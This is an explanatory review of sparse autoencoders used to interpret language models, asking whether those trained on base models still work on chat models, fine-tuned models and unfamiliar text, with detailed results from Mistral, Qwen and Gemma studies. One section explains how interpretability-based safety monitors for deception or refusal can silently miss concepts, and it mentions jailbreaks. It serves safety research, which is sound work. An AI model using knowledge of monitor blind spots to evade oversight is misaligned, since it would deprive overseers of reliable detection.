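# Do sparse autoencoders still work on chat models and unfamiliar text?

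## What a sparse autoencoder is and what can change after it is trained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, use SAEs because many of the items match something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a security flaw in code. They train an SAE on one model processing one body of text, usually a base model (one trained only to predict text) processing web pages. They often then apply it to a chat model in conversation, a long document, or a prompt written to get around the model's safeguards. Whether the SAE still works depends on what changed and on what "works" means.

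### The residual stream and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither module replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the running total after layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out normalisation steps:

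$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

This running total is the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is an activation, and most of the SAEs discussed here decompose these activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) examines Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model with 26 layers and 1,152 entries in each activation.

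Inspecting the entries one by one reveals little, because a single entry tends to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which says that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. When the concept is present, the activation has a large component along that direction. A concept represented this way is called a feature. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. There is room for the extra features because the number of directions at *nearly* right angles to one another can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions $n$, even though only $n$ directions can be at exact right angles. *Representational Capacity* (2026) builds its account on this property.

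In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. They trained a network to compress five artificial features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active all the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features became rare, the network began to store additional ones at overlapping angles. This overlap causes interference, so one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours. The interference does little harm when features are rare, because they seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can filter out the small amounts of noise that remain. Most concepts in language are rare in this sense. For example, hardly any tokens have to do with bridges in San Francisco.

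It is less certain how far this applies to large models. Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. Barez and colleagues still list superposition as a hypothesis, partly because SAE-like methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition, which makes a successful SAE weaker evidence for the theory than it looks.

### Encoder, sparsity rule, decoder

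Let $x$ be an activation with $n$ entries. An SAE has $M$ units, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and it processes $x$ in two steps:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i\, d_i$$

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix and adds a bias to get one score per unit, and then the function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of the scores to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each unit $i$ has its own direction $d_i$, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and the decoder adds up the directions of the few active units, weighted by their scores. The result $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The full set of directions is the dictionary.

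*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls a unit of the SAE a "latent" and uses "feature" only for a concept in the language model itself. Much earlier work uses "feature" for both. Separate words help here because a feature may correspond to one latent, several, or none.

Three sparsity rules are in common use:

- With an L1 penalty, training adds a cost proportional to the sum of the latents' activations, which drives most of them to zero but also shrinks the ones that ought to be large.
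- TopK, the rule that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted, keeps the $k$ highest scores for each token and zeroes the rest.
- JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold and passes a score through unchanged only if it exceeds that threshold.

To train the SAE, researchers run the language model over a large amount of text, collect the activations at one layer, and adjust the SAE's weights to minimise

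$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)\,\big]$$

The language model's own weights stay fixed. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $S(z)$, in the second term, is the sum of the latent activations for an L1 SAE and the number of active latents for a JumpReLU SAE. A TopK SAE needs no such term. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the tradeoff between reconstruction accuracy and sparsity. Researchers usually hold each direction $d_i$ at length one, because otherwise training could lower an L1 penalty by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, without making the activations any sparser.

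Training uses no labels. People, or another language model, name a latent afterwards by looking at the passages that activate it most. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) did this at scale in *Scaling Monosemanticity* for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chat model from Anthropic. Their largest SAE had about 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens.

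The $\mathbb{E}_x$ in the loss matters most for reuse because it averages the error over the training activations, so training gives directions to whatever lowers that average on *that* text in *that* model. Learning a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens barely lowers the average, so a dictionary of limited size will probably have no latent for it. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept was, the larger the dictionary had to be before it contained a matching latent.

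### How researchers score an SAE

Sparsity has a simple measure, L0, the average number of latents active per token. For accuracy, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists several measures, and they fall into two families. One family compares the reconstruction with the activation directly. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

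where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than outputting the mean every time. Explained variance is one minus FVU.

The other family looks at what the error does to the language model. Researchers run the model, swap $\hat{x}$ in for $x$ at the chosen layer, let the remaining layers carry on from there, and record how well the model predicts the next token. The score is the cross-entropy loss, in units called nats: minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, averaged over tokens. Two numbers come out of this:

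$$\text{loss increase} = L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{clean}}, \qquad \text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{clean}}$ is the loss of the untouched model and $L_{\text{deleted}}$ the loss when zeros replace the activation.

Loss recovered can look close to perfect even when the reconstruction makes the model's predictions noticeably worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that the clean loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.3, and the loss with the activation deleted is 10.0. Loss recovered is then $(10.0-2.3)/(10.0-2.0) = 7.7/8.0$, or 96.25%. But an increase of 0.3 nats means that the typical probability on the correct token (the geometric mean) falls by about a quarter, from about 13.5% to about 10%. The percentage is high because the reconstruction is compared with deletion, which performs very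 badly. A loss of 10 nats is equivalent to guessing uniformly among some 22,000 tokens, and almost any reconstruction does better than that. Even an SAE that raised the loss to 2.8, cutting the typical probability to about 6%, would still score 90%.

This happens with real SAEs too. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its pretraining compute. They argued for reporting the equivalent compute instead of the percentage of loss recovered. Scores from different locations in a model are also hard to compare. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream increased loss more than SAEs on the outputs of single attention or MLP modules, at about the same FVU. They conjecture that this is because all later layers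 depend on the residual stream, whereas a single module contributes only a small part of it.

All of these measures are averages over tokens. A few outlier tokens, such as the start-of-text marker, have activations many times longer than usual and can dominate a squared error. Averaging can also hide a rare but important failure. If a reconstruction raises the loss by 3 nats on one token in ten thousand, perhaps the word where a refusal begins, the average loss rises by only 0.0003 nats.

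There is also evidence that the standard scores can rank SAEs in the wrong order for a given purpose. *SAEBench* (2025) tested more than 200 SAEs on eight evaluations and found that one design, the Matryoshka SAE, did well at detecting concepts and separating them but scored worse on the usual measures of sparsity and fidelity. After several years of such work, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues still saw no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025).

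### Two models, two kinds of text

A base model is a network that has been pretrained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. A chat model is the same network after further training to follow instructions and converse. Developers typically fine-tune the base model on example instructions with good responses, then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. This training changes the weights but not the length of the activation vectors, so a base SAE (an SAE trained on a base model's activations) will run on the chat model without an error message, even if its output is bad.

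The text changes as well. A chat model receives its input inside a chat template, a fixed set of special markers that show where the user's message starts and stops and where the assistant's reply begins. The reply the model generates is called a rollout. Neither the markers nor the rollouts look much like an ordinary web page.

The model and the text can change independently. The grid below shows the possible combinations for an SAE trained on a base model's activations on web text.

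| | Web text | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model** | the training conditions | only the text differs |
| **Chat model** | only the weights differ | both differ |

People tend to change both the model and the text at once, moving from the top left cell to the bottom right. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, OpenAI researchers trained an SAE on the base version of GPT-4o with pretraining documents, then applied it to chat conversations in further-trained versions of the model. If an SAE does badly after both changes, you need a measurement in at least one of the other two cells to tell whether the new weights or the new text caused it. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) includes one by testing base SAEs on the base model with chat text, as well as on the base model with web text and the chat model with chat text.

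A "chat SAE" is an SAE trained on a chat model's activations, but the name doesn't specify the text that produced them either. For the chat version of Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues used the same web documents as for their base SAEs, with pieces of the chat template added. For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started from finished base SAEs and trained them further on the chat models' own rollouts, so of the two, only the Gemma 3 SAEs were trained on real conversations.

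### Format, length and hostile wording

Distribution shift is a difference between the activations an SAE was trained on and those it is applied to. Text from a different source than the training data is called out of distribution (OOD). The grid captures two large shifts, but others can occur within a single cell, such as a change of language. When Lieberum and colleagues tested their base SAEs on different parts of a public text collection, the loss increase was smallest on formulaic mathematics problems and largest on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They suspect this is because the SAEs were trained mostly on English text.

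Changing a prompt's format can shift an SAE's latent activity even when the words of the request stay the same. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports tests of 27 published SAEs, for models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, on 1,000 English prompts. In all 27, adding irrelevant context or a format wrapper to a prompt produced stronger recurring shifts in latent activity than small edits to its punctuation or wording did. A chat template is a format wrapper, so some of the effect that might be attributed to conversation could come from the template.

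Text can also be much longer than the passages an SAE was trained on. Gao and colleagues trained on passages of only 64 tokens, and the GPT-4o SAE was trained on passages of 1,024, while a long conversation or a legal contract can run to many thousands. In the middle of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error starts near zero, rises steeply over the first few tokens, and for the residual stream keeps climbing before it gradually levels off. An SAE trained only on very short passages wasn't trained on the later positions in that curve. Lieberum and colleagues used sequences of 1,024 tokens, so their measurements don't establish what the error would be at token 20,000.

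A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a chat model do what it was trained to refuse, for instance through role-play, unusual encodings or strings of apparent nonsense. The model and the template can both be the same ones the SAE was trained on, but an attacker chooses the text to defeat the safeguards, so the SAE's average performance on ordinary prompts is a poor guide to how it will do on jailbreaks.

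### Why people reuse SAEs anyway

Researchers reuse a base model's SAEs on its fine-tuned descendants mostly because training new ones takes so much compute and storage. The Gemma Scope release contained more than 400 SAEs, covering every layer of two models and a few layers of a third. Lieberum and colleagues put the compute at over 20% of what it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, and they stored about 20 pebibytes of activations on disk. Google DeepMind (2024) gave the compute as about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B, one of the models under study. The compute for a single SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, and a larger dictionary, which covers rare concepts better, increases both. One base model can have dozens of fine-tuned descendants, and few groups could train a new suite for each.

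A fixed SAE can also be used to measure how fine-tuning changes a model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* uses one this way. Because the SAE does not change during fine-tuning, any change in the latents must come from the model. But the latents can only capture changes along directions already in the SAE's dictionary. Any other changes end up in the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, which has no labelled features.

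This is the main danger for safety work. A monitor might watch a list of latents for deception, weapons or compliance with a harmful request, and raise an alarm when one becomes active. If the dictionary has no direction for one of these concepts, the concept remains in the error term or is spread thinly over latents with other labels, and later layers still use it. The monitor raises no alarm, and its user takes this as a sign of safety. Researchers have examined this problem most closely for the refusal direction, the average difference between a chat model's activations on harmful and harmless requests.

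An inactive latent is weak evidence that a concept is absent, even in a good dictionary. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) describe two known SAE behaviours in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies. In splitting, one concept is distributed over several latents. In absorption, a specialised latent partly replaces a general one, which then stays at zero on examples where it should be active. They list four possible reasons why a search for a concept fails: the representation under study, the constraints on the dictionary, the training data, and the encoding procedure. Distribution shift most directly concerns the training data.

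An SAE can also miss concepts when neither the model nor the text has changed. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAE on the model they were studying and still describe its set of latents as incomplete. McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture. So if a reused SAE lacks a concept, reuse may not be the cause. Checking this requires an SAE of similar size, trained on the target model and text, to see whether it lacks the same concept.

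### Reconstruction, meaning and coverage

Papers use the word "transfer" for at least three different findings, and some of the apparent disagreement between them comes from that.

Reconstruction transfers if the SAE still rebuilds the activations in the new setting. FVU and loss increase measure this, preferably alongside the scores of an SAE trained for that setting. *DLM-Scope* (2026) makes this comparison on Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked positions. It tests two SAEs on the instruction-tuned version of the model, one trained on the base version and the other trained with identical settings on the instruction-tuned version. The two performed almost identically at every layer tested except the deepest. This is good evidence about reconstruction, but it does not show what any individual latent responds to.

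A latent's meaning transfers if the latent still activates on the same thing. The reconstruction loss doesn't guarantee this, because it only requires the sum $\hat{x}$ to be accurate. For example, a latent that was active on apologies in novels might become active in the chat model whenever the assistant refuses a request. The reconstruction could still be excellent, but a researcher who trusted the old label would misread the conversation. Conversely, most labels may remain accurate while a few outlier tokens greatly increase the average error. Checking meaning requires looking at what activates the latent in the new setting, or testing whether the old description predicts its activity there.

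An SAE covers a concept if it has a latent, or a small group of latents, for that concept. It can have low reconstruction error and correct labels but still not cover the behaviour the user wants to monitor. Similarly, Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that reconstruction, recovery of a specified structure and preservation of behaviour should remain separate endpoints. Coverage is also the hardest of these properties to test. FVU can be computed without knowing what any latent stands for, but a coverage test needs a concept chosen in advance and examples with and without it, so it can only show whether the SAE covers the concepts tested.

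## Base-model autoencoders on chat models: Mistral, Qwen and Gemma

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues ran the first systematic test of reusing SAEs between base and chat models in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, an interim report posted in July 2024. They used three small open models, each with its chat version: Mistral-7B, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 0.5B and Google's Gemma v1 2B. For each pair, they trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, at the same middle layer of the residual stream, and then tested each SAE on the other model. They trained every SAE on the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, papers and code. The main scores also come from the Pile, on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens with no chat template, so the swap changes the model's weights but not the text.

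Base-model SAEs worked on the Mistral and Qwen chat models, judged by loss, but failed completely on Gemma's. They also failed on a few outlier tokens, which Kissane and colleagues removed before computing most of their scores.

### The Mistral swap, metric by metric

Each Mistral SAE had about 131,000 latents and decomposed the activation entering layer 16, halfway through the model. The four combinations scored as follows on the Pile, with outlier tokens removed.

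| SAE | Model | L0 | Loss increase (nats) | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 95 | 0.12 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Chat | Chat | 101 | 0.08 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Base | Chat | 126 | 0.10 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
| Chat | Base | 72 | 0.28 | 96.82% | 52.6% |

On the chat model, the two SAEs have nearly the same loss recovered, 98.85% for the base SAE and 99.01% for the chat SAE. Kissane and colleagues themselves call the metric's baseline, a loss of 10.37 nats with the activation deleted, very unrealistic. The loss increase is easier to interpret. The base SAE raises the loss by 0.02 nats more than the chat SAE does, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by a further 2%.

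The base SAE looks worse when measured by explained variance. It leaves 39.1% of the variance unexplained, against 30.8% for the chat SAE, so its error is about a quarter larger. It also uses more latents, 126 per token against 101. More active latents normally improve reconstruction, so the gap would probably be wider at equal sparsity. These SAEs use an L1 penalty, which lets the number of active latents (L0) rise on unfamiliar activations. A TopK SAE fixes that number, so the same mismatch would appear entirely as reconstruction error.

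The base SAE can miss much more variance with little extra damage to the loss because an error affects the loss only if it changes the model's next-token prediction, and the text here is web pages, books and code. On this text, the SAE could miss a direction that matters mainly when the model decides whether to answer a request while barely changing the loss. We can't tell from this experiment whether the missing variance is of that kind or is harmless noise.

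Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more useful SAE. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs for base models with SAEs for fine-tuned models. The fine-tuned models' SAEs had much lower L0 and lower reconstruction error on average, but the base models' SAEs were far better at detecting machine-generated text.

The Mistral swap worked less well in the opposite direction, with the chat SAE applied to the base model. The chat SAE raised the base model's loss by 0.28 nats, more than twice the 0.12 of the base model's own SAE, and explained variance fell to 52.6%. Only 72 latents were active per token. This is a little surprising, because if chat training only added features to those the base model already had, the older features would all still be in the chat SAE's training data, and it should work well on the base model. Kissane and colleagues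 do not explain the asymmetry.

This may be specific to Mistral, because Qwen doesn't show it. Qwen's chat SAE raised the base model's loss by 0.38 nats, nearly the same as the base SAE's 0.36. On the Qwen chat model, loss and explained variance rank the two SAEs in opposite orders. The base SAE raised the loss by only 0.24 nats, against 0.43 for the SAE trained on the chat model, but it explained only 59.2% of the variance, against 76.1%. Kissane and colleagues describe the Qwen results as similar to Mistral's. That is fair for the broad finding that loss stays close after a swap, but not for these details.

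### Ordinary instructions and the model's replies

Kissane and colleagues also tested the two Pile-trained SAEs on conversation, which the Pile scores don't measure. They took about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public set of everyday requests, and had Mistral-7B Instruct answer them by always choosing the most probable next token. Then they substituted each SAE's reconstruction at the tokens of either the user's prompt or the model's answer, again excluding outlier tokens.

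| Text | SAE | L0 | Loss increase (nats) | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | Chat | 101 | 0.08 | 69.2% |
| Pile | Base | 126 | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Rollouts | Chat | 168 | 0.30 | 54.4% |
| Rollouts | Base | 190 | 0.33 | 49.7% |
| User prompts | Chat | 95 | −0.08 | 62.6% |
| User prompts | Base | 147 | 0.00 | 52.3% |

On rollouts, the change of text reduced explained variance more than the change of model did. The chat SAE's explained variance was 14.8 points lower on rollouts than on the Pile, even though it was running on the model it was trained for. Replacing it with the base SAE lowered explained variance by another 4.7 points. This small gap between the two SAEs is limited evidence for the base SAE, because neither had been trained on conversations. An SAE trained on the chat model's own replies might have outperformed both.

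The loss figures somewhat exaggerate the effect of the text. The model predicted its own replies very confidently, with a clean loss of only 0.16 nats against 1.70 on the Pile, and almost any disturbance to such confident predictions raises the loss. The probability it gave to the next token of its own replies was typically about 85%, falling to 63% with the chat SAE in place and 61% with the base SAE.

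Loss figures mean very little on user prompts. With the chat SAE in place, the model predicted the user's words slightly better than without it (100.9% loss recovered). Instruction tuning does not train a model to predict what the user writes, as Kissane and colleagues point out, so a distortion can lower this loss by accident. The measure was erratic on Qwen's prompts, where the chat SAE raised the loss by 2.35 nats and the base SAE lowered it by 0.51. Explained variance doesn't have this problem, and by that measure the base SAE is about ten points behind the chat SAE on Mistral's prompts and twelve behind on Qwen's.

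The test also used only fifty everyday instructions. These would rarely make a model refuse, so the test provides little evidence about refusal, the behaviour that safety researchers most want to monitor.

### Outlier tokens

The tokens that Kissane and colleagues removed as outliers are rare. Their training recipe, from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), rescales the activations by one constant so that their average length equals the square root of the number of entries in each, which is 64 for Mistral-7B's 4,096 entries. They counted a Mistral activation as an outlier if its length exceeded 200, as it did for about 0.19% of tokens in the base model and 0.22% in the chat model. In the chat model, 53% of the outliers were start-of-text markers and 46% were newlines. In both Gemma models, every outlier was a start-of-text marker.

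Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, explain what such tokens do. When they ran short sentences through LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in a middle layer were enormous. The largest was around 2,000, while the median was 0.2. Setting these few numbers to zero at the layer where they first appeared destroyed the model's ability to predict text, but setting them to their average values changed almost nothing. The model therefore uses them as constants that carry hardly any information about the particular sentence. They suggest that a model stores such constants at the first token because every later position can attend to it, and at punctuation and newlines because those have little meaning to overwrite.

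An SAE at a middle layer cannot avoid them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the huge values through several Llama and Qwen models. One or two early modules write them into the residual stream, where they stay until a few modules near the end write opposite values that cancel them. (A different problem goes by a similar name. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, study entries that are large on *every* token, which leave many latents permanently inactive.)

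Putting the outlier tokens back lowers the base SAE's explained variance on the Mistral chat model from 60.9% to 32.2% and raises its mean squared error from 1,327 to 724,350. Since only about one token in 450 is an outlier, these figures imply that the squared error on an outlier is roughly 250,000 times that on an ordinary token. L0 rises from 126 to 170, or around 20,000 active latents per outlier. The chat SAE's scores barely change when the same tokens return, so the base SAE fails on outliers because it was trained on the base model, not because they are inherently hard to reconstruct.

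This needs explaining, because Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the huge values mostly keep their size and position through instruction tuning, in Mistral-7B among others. The likely explanation is the length of these activations. If an activation is 50 times longer than usual and fine-tuning alters it by 4%, the change alone is twice as long as an ordinary activation. A very long input also scales up the encoder's scores, so slight misalignments are magnified and thousands of latents can cross zero together. Some outliers are also new. In the Qwen base model, only the start-of-text marker was an outlier, but in the chat model 71% of the outliers were other tokens within the first ten positions, and the total share of outliers more than tripled.

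Mistral's loss is affected much less than the squared error, rising by 0.14 nats instead of 0.10. This could be because each module normalises its input, which removes errors in an activation's length and leaves only errors in its direction. Qwen's loss is affected more. With outliers included, its base SAE raises the chat model's loss by 0.70 nats, compared with 0.43 for the chat SAE. The base SAE did better with outliers removed, so for Qwen the choice of filter determines which SAE performs better.

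Kissane and colleagues argue that tokens this rare don't overturn the claim that SAEs mostly transfer, though they would have preferred not to drop any. A monitor loses nothing by skipping the start-of-text marker, since it comes before any content. Skipping newlines is a bigger problem, because they occur throughout conversations and some chat templates put one right before the assistant's reply.

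### Repairing the base SAE with 5 million tokens

Fixing the outlier problem took little extra training. Kissane and colleagues trained the Mistral base SAE further on the chat model's activations over 5 million tokens of the Pile. Training the chat SAE from scratch had used 800 million tokens, 160 times as many. They kept the original learning rate and L1 coefficient, cut the batch size from 4,096 to 256, and did not tune any of these settings. All the scores below include outlier tokens.

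| SAE on Mistral-7B Instruct | L0 | Loss increase (nats) | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, unchanged | 170 | 0.14 | 32.2% |
| Base, fine-tuned on 5 million tokens | 86 | 0.11 | 65.4% |
| Chat, trained from scratch | 101 | 0.08 | 69.4% |

The repaired SAE recovers most of the lost variance and uses fewer latents than either of the others, but it closes only half of the loss gap to the chat SAE. Qwen did better still with 2.5 million tokens. Its explained variance rose from −160.2% to 74.2%, compared with 76.2% for the SAE trained from scratch, and its loss increase fell to 0.39 nats, compared with 0.43 for that SAE.

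A repair that targets the loss directly might close more of the gap. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) added a term to the objective for the last 25 million tokens of ordinary SAE training, comparing the language model's output probabilities with and without the SAE. This cut the loss increase by 20–50% on the same model the SAE was trained on, which suggests that SAEs trained only on squared error have some easily correctable error even before they are moved to another model.

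Kissane and colleagues did not check whether the repaired SAE's latents are as interpretable as those of an SAE trained from scratch. Fine-tuning can change what a latent responds to, so labels made for the base SAE may no longer fit. The repair also used Pile text, so it fixed the mismatch between models but did not adapt the SAE to conversation.

### The failure on Gemma v1 2B

On Gemma v1 2B, the swap failed on ordinary tokens too. The chat SAE raised the chat model's loss by only 0.06 nats and explained 79.1% of the variance. The base SAE raised the same model's loss by 6.99 nats. Its explained variance was −1,499%, which means its squared error was about 16 times that of always outputting the average activation. On the model's own rollouts, the loss increase reached 19.13 nats.

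Using the chat SAE on the base model worked worse than the reverse. It raised the base model's loss from 2.11 to 98.30 nats, while deleting the activation altogether raised it only to 12.45, about what a model would get by guessing evenly across Gemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. At 98 nats, the model is confidently predicting the wrong tokens. The SAE was also no longer sparse, with about 6,900 of its 32,768 latents active on an average token.

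Kissane and colleagues call the model "unusually cursed" and attribute the failure to its weights. They credit Tom Lieberum with noticing that the weights of the base and chat versions of Gemma v1 2B differ far more than is normal for such pairs. The explanation is plausible, since a large change in weights may well change the activations. But it rests on one failure and two successes, and it doesn't explain why Google's training changed the weights so much. The problem does not affect the whole Gemma family, since Lieberum and colleagues found that base SAEs work almost as well as chat SAEs on a Gemma 2 chat model. For the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, the safe course is to train an SAE on the model itself. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) did this with 120 million tokens of web text.

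### Fine-tuning for mathematics and for Python

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a project for an AI safety course, Kutsyk and colleagues (2024) asked whether base SAEs still work on models fine-tuned for more specialised tasks than chat. They tested MetaMath, which is Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics problems, and a version of Gemma v1 2B fine-tuned on Python code. They used other researchers' published SAEs, at layer 8 of Mistral and layer 6 of Gemma, and ran them on the kind of text the SAEs were trained on. The loss and variance scores again exclude outlier tokens.

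| Model | L0 | Loss increase (nats) | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 83 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B MetaMath | 90 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Gemma v1 2B | 54 | 0.51 | 0.97 |
| Gemma v1 2B Python | 85 | 4.21 | −10.27 |

The Mistral rows show the earlier pattern again with a different SAE, layer and kind of fine-tuning. The loss increase hardly changes, and explained variance drops by ten points. The Gemma rows also show the base SAE failing again, but they are not independent evidence because the Python model started from Gemma's *chat* version, on which the base SAE had already failed in the first study.

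Kutsyk and colleagues then looked at individual latents, which the first study had not done. They sampled up to 1,000 latents that were neither very rare nor very common, ran the same tokens through the base and fine-tuned models, and correlated each latent's activity between them. The average correlation was 0.958 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. A typical Mistral latent therefore still responded to the same tokens, with about the same strength, after the mathematics training.

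Even in Gemma, around 10% of the sampled latents had a correlation above 0.8. Kutsyk and colleagues suggest that these may still be interpretable although the reconstruction as a whole has collapsed, but they add that the result could be noise, and they did not inspect the latents by hand. A high correlation shows that the encoder still detects the same thing, but not whether the fine-tuned model still uses the decoder's direction for it. They first thought they had settled this by measuring how similarly each latent's direction changes the two models' output probabilities, which gave 0.952 for Gemma. They soon added a correction that the SAE's directions are identical in both cases by construction, so the measure only shows that the model's final output matrix had barely changed.

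All the tests used the kind of text the SAEs were trained on, so the results also don't show how well the Mistral SAE would work on the mathematics problems that people use MetaMath for.

### Could anyone have predicted the failure?

The two studies suggest two candidates for a cheap test of transfer. One is the distance between the weights of the two models, which stood out for Gemma. The other is the similarity of their activations. Before running any SAE, Kutsyk and colleagues passed the same text through each base model and its fine-tuned version and measured the cosine similarity of the activations, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.965 for Mistral and 0.669 for Gemma. For two vectors of equal length,

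$$\frac{\|x_{\text{tuned}} - x_{\text{base}}\|^2}{\|x_{\text{base}}\|^2} = 2\,(1-\cos\theta)$$

so these similarities correspond to a squared difference of about 7% of the squared length for Mistral and 66% for Gemma.

Both measures rank the models correctly, but with only one success and one failure, any quantity that differs between the two models would appear to predict the outcome. The two studies cover only three base models, all small. Kutsyk and colleagues treat activation similarity as an unproven heuristic. Neither study provides a cut-off, and no model between Mistral and Gemma was available to test one on.

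Cosine similarity ignores length, which can matter a lot, as the outlier tokens show. It also doesn't distinguish a change along directions already in the dictionary from a change along new ones. In a later test on six model pairs, Galichin and colleagues found that base SAEs also reconstruct activations that have moved far from their base versions, and concluded that similarity alone does not explain transfer.

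Results from pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some of its weights to zero, suggest that plain weight distance is an unreliable guide to whether an SAE will transfer. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applies published SAEs to Gemma models pruned in two ways. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also takes into account how large the inputs to each weight usually are. With half of the weights removed from Gemma 3 1B, the SAE's FVU was 0.077 after magnitude pruning and 0.024 after Wanda, compared with 0.011 for the intact model. Magnitude pruning damaged the SAE's reconstruction more, even though removing the smallest weights changes the model by the least distance possible for a given number of deletions. Pruning differs from fine-tuning, but the result shows that weight distance can rank two models in the wrong order. A single distance for the whole model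 also can't show which layers' SAEs will transfer. In *DLM-Scope*, only the deepest layer caused problems.

Activation similarity at least measures something closer to the SAE's input, but computing it requires running both models over the same text. Running the SAE as well takes little extra compute and lets you measure its error directly. The published tests needed between 50,000 and 256,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of the number needed to train an SAE.

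## Published autoencoder suites on instruction-tuned models and long contexts

The first Mistral, Qwen and Gemma tests covered three small model pairs, at one middle layer each. Research groups that publish large collections of SAEs, known as suites, have since tested base SAEs on newer chat models, at more layers and with more conversations. Base SAEs work nearly as well as chat SAEs on these models when judged by next-token loss. They do less well on reconstruction error, and they can fail at the end of the network. Researchers have tested long documents much less.

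### Gemma 2 9B and its own replies

Gemma Scope is Google DeepMind's 2024 suite of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Nearly all are base SAEs, but Lieberum and colleagues also trained some chat SAEs for comparison. These cover the residual stream of the 9B chat model at layers 9, 20 and 31 of 42, and each has about 16,000 or 131,000 latents.

The test used a random sample of prompts from the data Google used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The chat model wrote 1,024 replies, sampling each token from its own predicted probabilities. Replacing the model's activations with a base SAE's reconstruction raised the loss on these replies by a small amount, only slightly more than a chat SAE's reconstruction did.

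This is better evidence than the Mistral rollouts because it comes from about twenty times as many replies and three layers instead of one. The replies were also sampled, which makes them less predictable than Mistral's and their loss less fragile.

However, the chat SAEs are a weak benchmark, as they were in the Mistral test, because they were not trained on real conversations either. The small gap between the base and chat SAEs is evidence that instruction tuning's changes to the model's weights did little harm. Lieberum and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data for anyone who needs lower error.

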